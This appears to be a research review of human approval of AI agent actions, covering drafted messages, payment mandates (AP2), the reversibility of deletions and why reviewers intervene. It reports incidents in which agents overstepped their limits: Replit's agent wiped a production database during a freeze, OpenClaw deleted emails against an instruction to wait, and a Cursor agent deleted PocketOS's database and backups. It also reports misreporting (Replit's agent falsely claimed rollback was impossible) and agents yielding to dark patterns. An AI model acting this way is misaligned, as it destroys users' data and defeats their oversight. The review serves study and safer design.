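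*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed clinicians at a hospital that does not work in English. They did not use the AI draft for 42% of messages, and some who started from it deleted nearly all of it. The 43% of physicians who used more than a tenth of the draft kept about 86% of its words in the final message.

Physicians who kept the draft spent less time writing but took longer between reading the patient's message and acting on it, so their total time in the inbox stayed about the same. The study suggests that clinicians may still have valued the drafts because the drafts reduced mental effort or had clearer or kinder wording. Checking a message before an agent sends it also takes time, even when the user changes little.

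Clinicians at other hospitals have used AI drafts less. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on AI-drafted replies. In real-world pilots, few clinicians adopted the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before sending. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt their workload had fallen.

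The same review found that evaluators often rated AI drafts at least as highly as clinicians' replies for clarity and information. Most of the 35 studies used simulated or de-identified messages. Evaluators in such studies are not responsible for the reply, whereas a clinician may know the patient and will have to deal with any misunderstanding. Good ratings are therefore weak evidence that people would let an agent send the message.

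Frequent editing does not prove that sending the drafts unread would be dangerous. Researchers commonly measured message length and edit distance (the amount of change needed to turn one text into another), and both can give a new greeting more weight than a corrected dose. To decide whether an agent may send a kind of message by itself, a designer would need to know how many edits fixed something that mattered.

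Clinicians appear to edit less when the text is not a reply to a patient. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined visit notes that software wrote after listening to the appointment. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat). The software vendor supplied editing figures for only 960 of the 7,545 notes, so the other notes may have differed. Even so, editing varied so much that a single rule for how much checking a draft needs would suit few of these physicians.

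Medical messages carry unusual professional responsibilities, and people may be less careful with other messages. Many participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment accepted drafts that leaked confidential details, although the choice was hypothetical. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* still wanted to confirm an email before it went out. Together with the hospital results, these findings support letting agents draft freely and ask before sending. They also suggest that the final check will catch some mistakes much better than others, since people who correct a message's tone may overlook confidential details in it.

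### Finding a product, filling a basket and paying

Shopping also has stages that a user can approve separately: finding a product, putting it in a basket and paying. AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* describes how its writer had Operator research a laptop, flights and groceries. The agent was ready to spend the writer's money once the writer approved. Google's Chrome agent can compare products and fill a basket, and may then leave the user to pay.

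Yan's experiment suggests that approval of small purchases depends more on whether the task requires them than on what they cost. People who saw a prompt for every action mostly refused the insurance and the lounge pass, but rarely refused required actions, including a more expensive airport ride. The experiment cannot show at what price people would start to object, because all three amounts were small and participants were not spending their own money.

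Wheeler and colleagues also asked hypothetical questions in their survey, where respondents were divided over personal finance. The finance question covered a whole task, so the same people might answer differently about letting an agent buy groceries.

If users keep only the payment step for themselves, the agent still makes earlier choices that affect what they pay for. A website may preselect an expensive option or reveal a fee only on the last page. Designers call such manipulative layouts dark patterns. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six agents against 16 kinds of dark pattern. The agents often failed to recognize the manipulation, and even when they recognized it, they tended to prioritize finishing the task. In one case, an agent subscribing to a creator's content agreed to personalized advertising without asking the user, because a misleading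 question made consent look compulsory.

Some participants supervised an agent and could approve or veto its actions. Tang and colleagues found that this helped the human and agent together avoid more of the manipulation, but the supervisors' attention narrowed and their mental workload rose. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and current agents may resist manipulative designs better. But a user who sees only a total and a "confirm" button may still not learn that the agent accepted a more expensive delivery option three pages earlier.

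How much a user loses on a mistaken purchase depends on whether it can be refunded, as well as on its price. If an agent buys the wrong $199 shoes and returning them costs $10, the user loses $10 and some time. If it buys a $60 concert ticket for the wrong night and the seller gives no refunds, the user may lose the full $60. An agent that asks for approval only on purchases over $100 would interrupt the user about the shoes but buy the ticket without asking.

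The merchant affects the same calculation. A user may trust a familiar shop to deliver the goods and honor a return, but have no idea whether an unfamiliar one will. A rule that allows purchases only from named shops addresses this directly, but it also excludes better offers elsewhere.

Google's warning makes users responsible for unexpected purchases, which gives them a reason to keep the final decision. Orders placed by agents also raise liability questions that ordinary card payments do not. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer as parties that could be responsible for a mistaken transaction. The protocol does not settle which of them is responsible, but it provides signed records that payment networks can use to decide.

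### How a signed mandate limits spending

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard for payments that agents make. The user can approve the final basket, as in an ordinary purchase, or approve a set of limits and leave. The user signs these limits in documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and where, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops open standards, says the payment mandate covers amount, instrument and timing.

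With the user absent, a purchase works as follows under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and its accompanying documentation.

1. The user describes the purchase. The agent repeats back what it has understood and drafts the two mandates.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the mandates to the user. This is a screen that runs on ordinary code, and AP2 does not allow a language model to operate it. The user proves their identity, for example with a fingerprint, and consents. The surface then signs the mandates, which are "open" because no final basket exists yet. They include an identifying key for the agent, so that another agent cannot use them.
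3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed checkout with the items and the price.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for this particular checkout. Each contains a hash, a short code computed from the checkout that would no longer match if anyone altered the details.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the user's payment details. The provider checks the limits and issues a payment token for this purchase.
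6. The merchant compares the basket with the limits in the checkout mandate and starts the payment. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts, which either side can use as evidence in a dispute.

All of these checks must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input. Persuasive text on a web page might lead the agent to put the wrong items in the basket, but it cannot make the credential provider's software raise the limit.

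If the basket breaks a limit, the merchant or the credential provider rejects it. They can also bring the user back to approve the actual basket, as in an ordinary permission prompt. A mandate thus works like a standing rule that allows purchases within the limits and requires the user's approval for others. It is much more specific than the single rule for all spending in Yan's experiment.

For checkout, AP2 defines limits on merchants and items. The basket must exactly match the kind and quantity of items requested, although the user can list acceptable alternatives, such as a red or a blue pair of the same shoes. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* lists the limits on payment: a budget, a range of amounts, permitted payees and payment instruments, a range of dates, and rules for repeated purchases.

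### One purchase with numbers

AP2's documentation contains a sample mandate for one pair of gold sneakers in women's size 9, from a shop called Demo Merchant. The mandate expires one hour after it begins. The sneakers cost $199. Suppose the user also limits the total to $210 and names Demo Merchant as the only payee. The table shows what would happen to six baskets the agent might bring to checkout.

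| Basket | Total | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair with $8 shipping, after 20 minutes | $207 | Goes through | Within every limit |
| One pair with $15 shipping, after 20 minutes | $214 | Stops | Over the amount |
| One pair from another shop, after 20 minutes | $185 | Stops | Merchant not on the list |
| One pair with $9 insurance as a separate item, after 20 minutes | $208 | Stops | Contains an extra item |
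| One pair with $8 shipping, after 75 minutes | $207 | Stops | Permission has expired |
| One pair with $8 shipping and no right of return, after 20 minutes | $207 | Goes through | No limit covers returns |

A price limit alone would have let the insurance through. It resembles the $12 policy that Yan's agent added without being asked, but here the item limit blocks it even if nobody notices it. That works only if the merchant lists the insurance separately instead of including it in the price of the shoes.

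The user would probably have liked to save money with the $185 offer, but the agent has no authority to buy from another shop and must come back for a new mandate. Someone who cares more about the price could name several merchants in advance, but would then have to trust each of them.

The sample checkout mentions 30-day returns, but neither AP2's two built-in checkout limits nor the payment limits that Eco lists cover refund terms. A user who would accept the shoes only with a right of return cannot set that condition with these limits. AP2 lets developers define new limits, so they could add one for refunds.

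The mandate also limits the user's total loss to $210, because once the agent has presented one checkout, it may not use the same mandate for another unless it receives a rejection. With a general "always allow" for purchases, an agent that mistakenly placed the $207 order three times would spend $621.

The agent drafts the mandates, so if it has misunderstood the size, the user may sign for the wrong shoes, and every later check will confirm that the purchase is authorized. Catching the error then depends on how carefully the user reads the screen in step 2. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign with its own key after the user consents, and one company may fill several or all of the roles. If the same company supplies the agent, runs the trusted surface and holds the card details, fewer independent parties can catch its mistakes.

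The same approach would be harder to apply to messages. A rule could limit an agent to certain recipients, one account and a set period, and ordinary code could check all three limits. Code could not so easily check what a message reveals or promises, which was the problem with the invoice file in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

It is too early to tell how people will use spending mandates. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and donated it to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026. Lumar's *AP2* still rated the protocol's adoption as "early pilots" on July 28, 2026, and noted that nobody had independently measured the results.

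## Deletions and other operations that are hard to undo

A user can often restore a file that an agent deleted, sometimes within seconds. Restoring a production database, which holds the data for a company's live service, may take hours or fail. Both operations might appear as "delete" in a permission prompt. To withhold only the dangerous one, the reviewer has to know how reversible each is, meaning how fully, how easily and for how long someone can undo its effects.

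How reversible an operation is depends on whether it can be undone, how hard that is, how long the option stays available, and whether other people have already acted on the result. The table covers five operations. Two involve version control, usually with Git, where a "commit" is a saved version of the files and a "branch" is a separate line of work. A remote branch is the copy on the team's shared server.

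| Operation | Undo | Cost | Time limit | What others may have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a file in a version-controlled folder | Bring back the last commit | Seconds, plus any changes nobody had committed | None while the history exists | Edited the same file |
| Empty a mailbox into the trash | Move the messages back | Minutes | Often about 30 days, or until someone empties the trash | Waited for a reply |
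| Delete a remote branch | Upload it again from somebody's copy | Minutes with a copy, perhaps impossible without one | Depends on the server and on who keeps a copy | Started work that depends on it |
| Drop (delete) a production database | Restore a backup | Downtime, plus every record newer than the backup | As long as the backup lasts | Tried to use the service and failed |
| Give an outsider access to a folder | Remove the access | Seconds | None | Copied the files |

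Removing an outsider's access is quick, but the outsider keeps anything they have already copied. If an agent mistakenly removes the user's own administrator rights, that can be harder to fix, because somebody else has to restore them.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies an action as fully restorable if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the person in charge can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. It ranks three other kinds of action below these: those that a further step can remedy at a known cost, such as a booking that can be canceled for a fee; those that need another person or unlimited effort to repair; and those that are irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses a similar test, calling an action irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation costs too much.

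Undoing an action can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit as if from a colleague, and then restored the original from a saved copy. The restored file matched the original exactly, but the colleague's edit was lost in every trial. Merging the versions kept the colleague's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the software left the conflict for a person to resolve. In Git, a standard command for undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

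### Sorting actions by impact and reversibility

In *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), Zhang, Schoop and colleagues made an early attempt to classify what an agent can do on a phone. With 12 experts, they developed ten general categories, including effects on the user, effects on other people and reversibility. Reversibility had five values: an action could be undone in one step, in several steps, in several steps before a deadline, in a way that depends on the stage of the process, or only with outside help. Undoing an order, for example, depends on the stage, because the buyer can easily cancel before the shop ships it but has to return it afterwards.

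Fifteen participants recorded actions that they thought users would not want an agent to take alone. Annotators rated the impact of these actions by how much control they would want over them. An action had minimal impact if the annotator would let it run automatically, moderate impact if they would want to confirm it or see a summary first, and significant impact if they would want to step in themselves. They rated 26.8% of the 209 usable recordings minimal, 49.3% moderate and 23.9% significant.

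The first two annotators of each action agreed on its impact level 95.0% of the time but on its reversibility only 55.5% of the time. Part of the gap is because annotators had more options for rating reversibility. Even so, people could agree that they wanted to approve an action while disagreeing about whether they could undo it.

Language models did poorly at judging both impact and reversibility. The best model on impact matched the annotators' level 58.4% of the time, while answering "moderate" every time would have scored about 49%. The best result for reversibility was 67.1%. Models often overestimated impact, and one rated clearing an already empty calculator history as significant. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

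Later attempts show that weak models are only part of the difficulty. Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools by reversibility with AI assistance, and one of them then reviewed a sample. The reviewer's 148 ratings matched the original labels 75 times, were more cautious 67 times and less cautious six times. The review was not independent, because the reviewer mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. The mismatches are still informative, because some came from different assumptions about whether an outsider might see the change and who could repair it, and readers often can't tell either from a tool's description.

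Developers can mark a tool as "read-only" or "destructive" under the Model Context Protocol. Waghmare and Sufi could compare these marks with their own labels for 481 tools. For 61 of them, using the developers' marks instead would have changed whether the agent asked for approval. Neither set of labels is known to be correct.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested a program that blocks an agent's actions when it finds no reliable way to undo them. Before each call that would change something, the program looked for a sequence of steps that would reverse the change, scored the sequence by its weakest step and blocked the call if the score was too low. In simulated airline service, four of six models completed their tasks better with the program. Across airline, retail and telecom tasks, results improved in only eight of 18 combinations of model and setting, and stronger models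 often did worse with it. A customer may want an irreversible change, so blocking every such action also blocks useful work.

### Replit's agent and the production database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose tools create software from users' descriptions. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any changes to the live system. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* identifies the command as "npm run db:push", which changed the database's structure and destroyed data.

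Nobody saw that change before it ran, although the agent had instructions to show all proposed changes first. A reviewer could have withheld only this command and let the agent keep writing and testing code. Lemkin had in effect already refused the command by declaring the freeze. The freeze failed because it was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent's credentials still worked on the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, afterwards announced automatic separation of development and production databases, along with a planning-only mode.

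The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back because it had destroyed every version. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that explicitly covers database changes, but Analytics India Magazine reported that the deletion could not be reversed. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim. An agent's claim that data can or cannot be recovered is weak evidence, and a user can check it against the hosting service's own backups.

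### An inbox and an instruction to wait

The safety researcher in Yan's example was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. Her instruction, which TechBriefly (2026) quotes, ended "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using.

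The agent skipped the confirmation she had asked for, so she had no chance to refuse. Her instruction was a sensible partial approval, which let the agent read and make suggestions but required her confirmation for every deletion. To enforce this, she would have needed to withhold the agent's ability to delete, for example by giving it read-only access to the mailbox.

Yue had tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well enough to earn her trust. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its record of a long conversation to make room for more. Compaction may have removed her instruction. A read-only connection would have prevented the deletions whatever the agent remembered. How serious a case like this is also depends on how the agent deletes. Moving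 200 emails to the trash leaves time to restore them, while deleting them permanently may not.

### "Clean up old branches"

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases adapted from the company's internal log of agent incidents. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

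Anthropic does not report whether the user saw a permission prompt or recovered the branches. If a prompt appeared, it might have shown only a command and a pattern, leaving the reviewer to work out which branches the pattern matched. The reviewer needed to withhold only the deletion on the shared server. The agent could still have listed old branches and removed local ones after checking that they held no unsaved work.

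Anthropic says its automated reviewer would now block this action because the request was vague and the deletion was destructive and irreversible. "Irreversible" may be too strong, since any colleague with an up-to-date copy could upload the branch again. But the automated reviewer cannot check whether such a copy exists, so treating the deletion as irreversible is reasonable.

### Misjudging what can be recovered

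Reviewers seem to care about reversibility when they can recognize it. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* wanted approval more for the email than for any other task (4.65 out of 5), which the study attributes to the email being both irreversible and visible to an outsider. They wanted it less for checking a final assignment before submission, even though the stakes were higher. However, the agent only checked the assignment, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of irreversibility from the effect of acting rather than advising.

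People may not know whether a particular deletion can be undone. In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote that a single call to its hosting provider, Railway, removed the database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explained that the same deletion through Railway's programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a different deletion that month, a Railway employee told another customer that the 48 hours applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. Someone who knew the dashboard could easily have approved the agent's call, believing they could reverse it.

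Railway at first indicated that it could not recover PocketOS's data, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later restored it, apparently in full. PocketOS still suffered disruption, including a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

A deletion can remove files outside the folder it appears to target. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted about 48,000 real project files when its user had told it to change only a test copy. The agent misjudged where the copy ended because of a Windows directory junction, a folder that leads to another location. A reviewer shown only the path to the test folder could have made the same mistake.

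Some hard-to-undo actions do not look like deletions. "Close tab" would seem harmless in a permission prompt, and it is for most tabs, but it can lose unsaved text. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost unsaved text from a rich-text editor, which allows formatting.

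### Making mistakes easier to undo

A reviewer has less reason to refuse an action that is easy to undo. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check because the user can review those edits through version control. This is reasonable for files already under version control, but it gives less protection to uncommitted work.

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to volumes deleted through its API (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). The delay helps only if someone notices in time. If an agent deletes a little-used database at 6 p.m. on Friday, it can be restored only until 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone returns to work.

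Backups work best where the agent cannot reach them. In November 2026, according to Cross, Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes while renumbering pages. Baude recovered them through Dropbox's version history, which the agent could not reach. The PocketOS backups gave no such protection because they disappeared with the database. Backups can also be incomplete. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that an agent mistook a live database for a test one, and the backups restored only part of the data.

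Software can also save the earlier state just before each risky action, and ask for approval only if the save fails. Waghmare and Sufi estimated from recorded agent runs that saving file contents first would have removed only one of 1,904 prompts in ordinary runs, because few of the actions were eligible. It would have removed 14 prompts in runs where an attacker had planted instructions. The software could have restored all the affected files, but a reviewer would have lost 14 chances to notice the attack.

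A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. For the old branches, it would list every branch the pattern matched, so the user could strike out the ones to keep. The approval should then cover only the branches left on the list. UT Austin's lecture recommends tying each approval to the exact action and conditions the person reviewed, making it expire soon, such as after 15 minutes, and checking again just before the action runs. If a colleague added work to one of the branches in the meantime, the software would stop and ask for approval again.

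Agents can run some checks themselves. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) had agents predict the effect of each change, list ways the prediction could be wrong, and test those possibilities with steps that altered nothing. On difficult simulated tasks, success rose by 14.9 to 25.2 percentage points over the best alternative. Asking an agent to reconsider achieves less. In *SEAM* (2026), asking an agent whether to submit or stop reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 points, but had almost no effect when the agent had read the crucial fact several steps earlier. Long tasks, such as the one in Yue's inbox, often depend on an instruction given much earlier.

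After an agent makes a mistake, users may still want to choose the repair. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked people to compare plans for recovering from harm an agent had caused. They generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted repairs to more thorough ones, but agreement between two people judging the same pair of plans was low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An agent that automatically restores last night's backup could therefore discard a morning's work that its user would rather have kept.

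These protections leave reviewers with fewer actions to withhold. An agent whose deletions can be undone for 48 hours can still cause permanent loss if it is also allowed to empty the trash, delete the backups or shorten the time the service keeps them. Reviewers have good reason to withhold those operations even where they allow ordinary deletions.

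## Why reviewers withhold an action

A reviewer who stops an agent from deleting a production database probably fears losing the data. But reviewers also refuse cheap, harmless actions and approve some dangerous ones, so fear of harm can't be the whole explanation. Research on delegation suggests four other reasons: the action does not fit the task, the agent seems likely to do it badly, the reviewer will have to answer for the result, or the reviewer keeps more control than other people do. The table applies each reason to the work trip.

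| Explanation | In the trip example | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of harm | The reviewer might need the old files | People refuse more as the possible damage grows |
| Poor fit with the task | The reviewer never asked for insurance | People refuse unrequested actions, even cheap ones |
| Doubt about competence | The agent may get the pickup address wrong | People refuse less as the agent proves reliable |
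| Responsibility | The host will hold the reviewer to whatever the email promises | People refuse more when they must answer for the result, even if the agent works well |
| Personal habit | The reviewer checks everything, or nothing | Refusals differ more between people than between actions |

Several of these explanations can apply to one refusal. Someone who protects the old files may fear losing them and may also never have asked for the deletion. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need comparisons that vary one and hold the others constant.

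### Harm or a poor fit with the task

Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers why they step in while a coding agent is working. Fifty-seven percent watch the agent's output and intervene when needed.

| Reason for stepping in | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than requested | 51% |
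| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

In these answers, developers seem to step in more often because an action doesn't fit what they wanted than because they fear harm. But they can step in only over problems that arise and that they notice, and agents probably misunderstand tasks much more often than they propose something destructive.

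Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, found a similar imbalance in 163,487 Reddit posts. They identified 6,623 complaints about how an agent had handled a task. Ignored instructions made up 13.0% of these, departures from the expected course 11.5%, work outside the task 7.5%, and exposed information only 2.5%. They then asked 73 experienced users about such failures. Users considered the more severe failures harder to notice, and only one of the 14 people asked about exposed information had experienced it. Developers may therefore step in mostly over misunderstood tasks, even if they fear a leaked password more.

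Harm was more prominent when Wu and colleagues asked where agents should pause and check in. Sixty-five percent wanted the agent to stop before touching code that was critical, security-sensitive or in live use, and 57% wanted it to stop when instructions were ambiguous.

Some of these preferences matched the problems developers had run into. Developers who had stepped in because the agent misunderstood a task more often wanted it to check in about ambiguous instructions (66%, against 40% of other developers). Those who had stepped in over excessive changes more often wanted a check-in when the agent departed from its plan (59% against 34%). Stepping in over risky commands did not predict a preference for any particular check-in, possibly because developers want to approve dangerous changes whether or not they have had to stop one.

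Yan's experiment separates fit from harm better, because the same people judged requested and unrequested actions. Those who saw a prompt for every action mostly refused the unrequested $12 insurance but rarely refused required actions such as the $35 ride. If they were mainly afraid of losing money, they would have refused the ride more often than the insurance. Personal habit can't explain the difference either, since the same people made both decisions. Yet nearly everyone allowed the unrequested call to the airport. Poor fit may lead people to refuse only when the action also costs them money or intrudes on their privacy.

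### When danger does not make people careful

*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people prefer to do destructive operations themselves, as they should if they mainly fear harm. In the experiment, 73 students managed posts and users on a website built for the study. Fifty of them had an AI assistant and could either ask it to do each of 16 tasks or do the task by hand. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task for deleting, the same as for reading records, compared with 0.35 for creating and 0.25 for updating. These differences could be due to chance.

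The experiment is a weak test of fear, because the researchers had assigned every deletion and the students had nothing of their own to lose. Dizon and colleagues also call the result inconclusive, since a count of messages cannot show whether students took more care over deletions. The result does suggest that people don't automatically avoid delegating a deletion when they want the thing deleted.

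Wu and colleagues' results on approvals are harder to reconcile with fear of harm. As described earlier, most of the developers they studied often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Developers who knew of incidents or worrying practices were more likely to do this than those who knew of none. Their odds were still 2.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8) after the researchers adjusted for experience with agents and recruitment method.

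The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, showed the same pattern. For six of the seven kinds of action, they said they approved actions without close review more often. Even developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful with actions. Of these, 61% often approved at least one kind without close review, compared with 67% of other developers.

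Knowing about incidents probably does not make people careless. Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers may pay less attention to prompts because they watch the agent as it works. Others may already have blocked the worst actions, since 53% restrict what their agents can access. But in the survey, developers who gave agents more independence showed no sign of compensating with more safeguards, and they tended to approve actions without close review more often.

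Approving without close review is not the same as never refusing, so these results cannot show that fearful developers refuse less.

### Competence and the final say

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an agent that ran in their browser. Each person did ten standard tasks and ten of their own choosing, and could pause the agent or take over at any step. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, shows when people intervened, and participants gave three motives in their comments.

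- **Correcting errors.** The agent selected the wrong item, acted too early or repeated itself, so the user put it back on course.
- **Enforcing preferences.** The agent overlooked a requirement such as shoes "under $100", or made a choice the user had not specified. Some users realized that they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw what the agent was doing.
- **Helping the agent past obstacles.** The agent could not handle a drop-down menu, a captcha or a page that failed to load. Huq and colleagues also include cases where users took over in advance to prevent a mistake, especially one they could not undo.

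Errors and obstacles are problems with the agent's competence, whereas preferences concern whether its actions suit the user. Fear of harm appears only in cases where users took over in advance. However, about 58% of the tasks people chose for themselves involved looking up information, so they had little to fear. Huq and colleagues do not report how often each motive occurred, so we can't tell from CowCorpus which matters most. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and a current one would probably need less help with menus.

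People may want to approve an action even when they think the agent can do it well. For example, students objected when an agent sent an email without confirming it with them first. *Assistant or Actor?* calls this "delegation regret", meaning dissatisfaction that an agent acted beyond what the user would have authorized, even if the result was good. One student had told the agent to send the email but still wanted a chance to add or remove something first. In another task, eight of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file, although the schedule was useful.

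The study does not fully separate students' wish for a final say from their doubts about the agent's competence. Students rated the agent's success at the email task 3.70 out of 5, compared with at least 4.30 for each of the other four tasks. Some may have wanted to check the email because they expected mistakes. A better test would give everyone the same email and vary only what they knew about the agent's past performance.

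Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. In 66% of the 175 usable answers, developers asked for more reliable work. They also asked for agents to show what they were doing and why (35%), for firm limits on what agents could do (34%), and for ways to contain or undo mistakes (19%). At least one of these three protections appeared in 59% of the answers. Better performance would therefore probably persuade some developers to withhold less, while others would still want to see and limit what the agent does.

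### Answering for the result

Choudhuri and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on responsibility. Their 448 Microsoft developers described where they did and did not want AI in their work. The researchers sorted 1,535 answers into five levels of autonomy:

1. The AI has no role.
2. The AI makes suggestions.
3. The AI produces work that takes effect only if the developer approves it.
4. The AI decides and acts unless the developer stops it.
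5. The AI acts on its own.

In 74% of answers, developers chose level 3 or lower. They also rated how accountable they felt for each task, how important and demanding it was, and how much they identified with it. The researchers then estimated how these ratings related to two thresholds: letting the AI produce work instead of only suggesting it, and letting its decisions stand without approval.

A one-standard-deviation increase in accountability was associated with 18% lower odds of letting the AI produce the work. One developer said that approving code "puts my name on it". The importance of the task had no clear effect. This suggests that accountability matters separately from the stakes, although importance is only a rough measure of possible harm.

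At the second threshold, accountability had no clear effect. Developers who identified more strongly with a task had 22% lower odds of letting the AI's decisions stand, and those who found a task more demanding had 20% higher odds. The estimates are too uncertain to show that accountability matters more at one threshold than the other.

The result for identity suggests that people also keep some work because they like it, a motive outside the five explanations. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill, and 59% did so when the work would be faster or easier to do themselves. Designers therefore can't assume that every withheld task is dangerous.

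Responsibility can also give people a reason to reject good work. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, presents a mathematical model in which workers forecast an uncertain outcome using their own information and an algorithm's signal. Less skilled workers should follow the algorithm, but they sometimes override it because their choice affects how skilled they appear. By the same logic, an employee might reject an agent's sound proposal so as not to look dispensable. The model shows that such behavior can be rational but doesn't measure how common it is.

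People who feel responsible for an action may still approve it when they should refuse. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 46% of developers worried about having to answer for code that they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like their own. But half sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

### Differences between people

Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). More than half gave high autonomy (4 or 5) for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning. Developers disagreed about every activity. For example, 12% supervised agents closely on testing, and 13% let them work independently on planning.

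To compare these two sources of variation, the researchers treated each rating as the sum of four parts:

*rating = overall average + developer's tendency + activity's tendency + remainder*

Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance in the ratings (95% confidence interval 22.7 to 32.7) and differences between activities for only 2.1% (0.4 to 4.8), so most of the variance was explained by neither. The developer share implies a correlation of only about 0.28 between one developer's ratings for two different activities. How much freedom a developer gives an agent in testing therefore only weakly predicts how much they allow in planning.

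Two other studies found large differences between people. In Dizon and colleagues' experiment, differences between students accounted for about half the variation in how much they used the assistant. The researchers told 25 of the 50 students to rely on it as much as possible, but this raised average use only modestly, and some still hardly used it. In Choudhuri and colleagues' study, everything the researchers measured, including the type of work, explained about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. Allowing each developer a different starting level raised this to 49%.

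The type of work still mattered in that study. Developers' odds of accepting a higher level of autonomy were 67% lower for a group of tasks that included mentoring, communication and learning than for writing and fixing code, and 58% lower for design and planning. Wu and colleagues found smaller differences between activities. They suggest one reason is that people may accept an arrangement in principle but follow habit or convenience in practice. Many agents also apply one permission setting to a whole session or project, making it harder to treat each activity differently.

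None of these studies shows that the differences are habits. A developer may give agents little autonomy because of an employer's rules, confidential code or a bad experience. Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers with more AI experience and more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy, but these factors explained only a small part of the variation. Dizon and colleagues suspect a general tendency to trust machines but did not measure it. To establish a habit, researchers would need to follow the same people across different tasks, agents and employers.

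CowCorpus shows in more detail how people differ. Huq and colleagues measured how often and when each of the 20 users intervened, how many steps they took, and whether they handed control back. They then sorted the users into four styles.

| Style | How often the user steps in | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | No clear pattern | The agent usually finishes alone |
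| Takeover | Seldom | Late | The user usually keeps control |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Control passes back and forth |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | The user hands control back |

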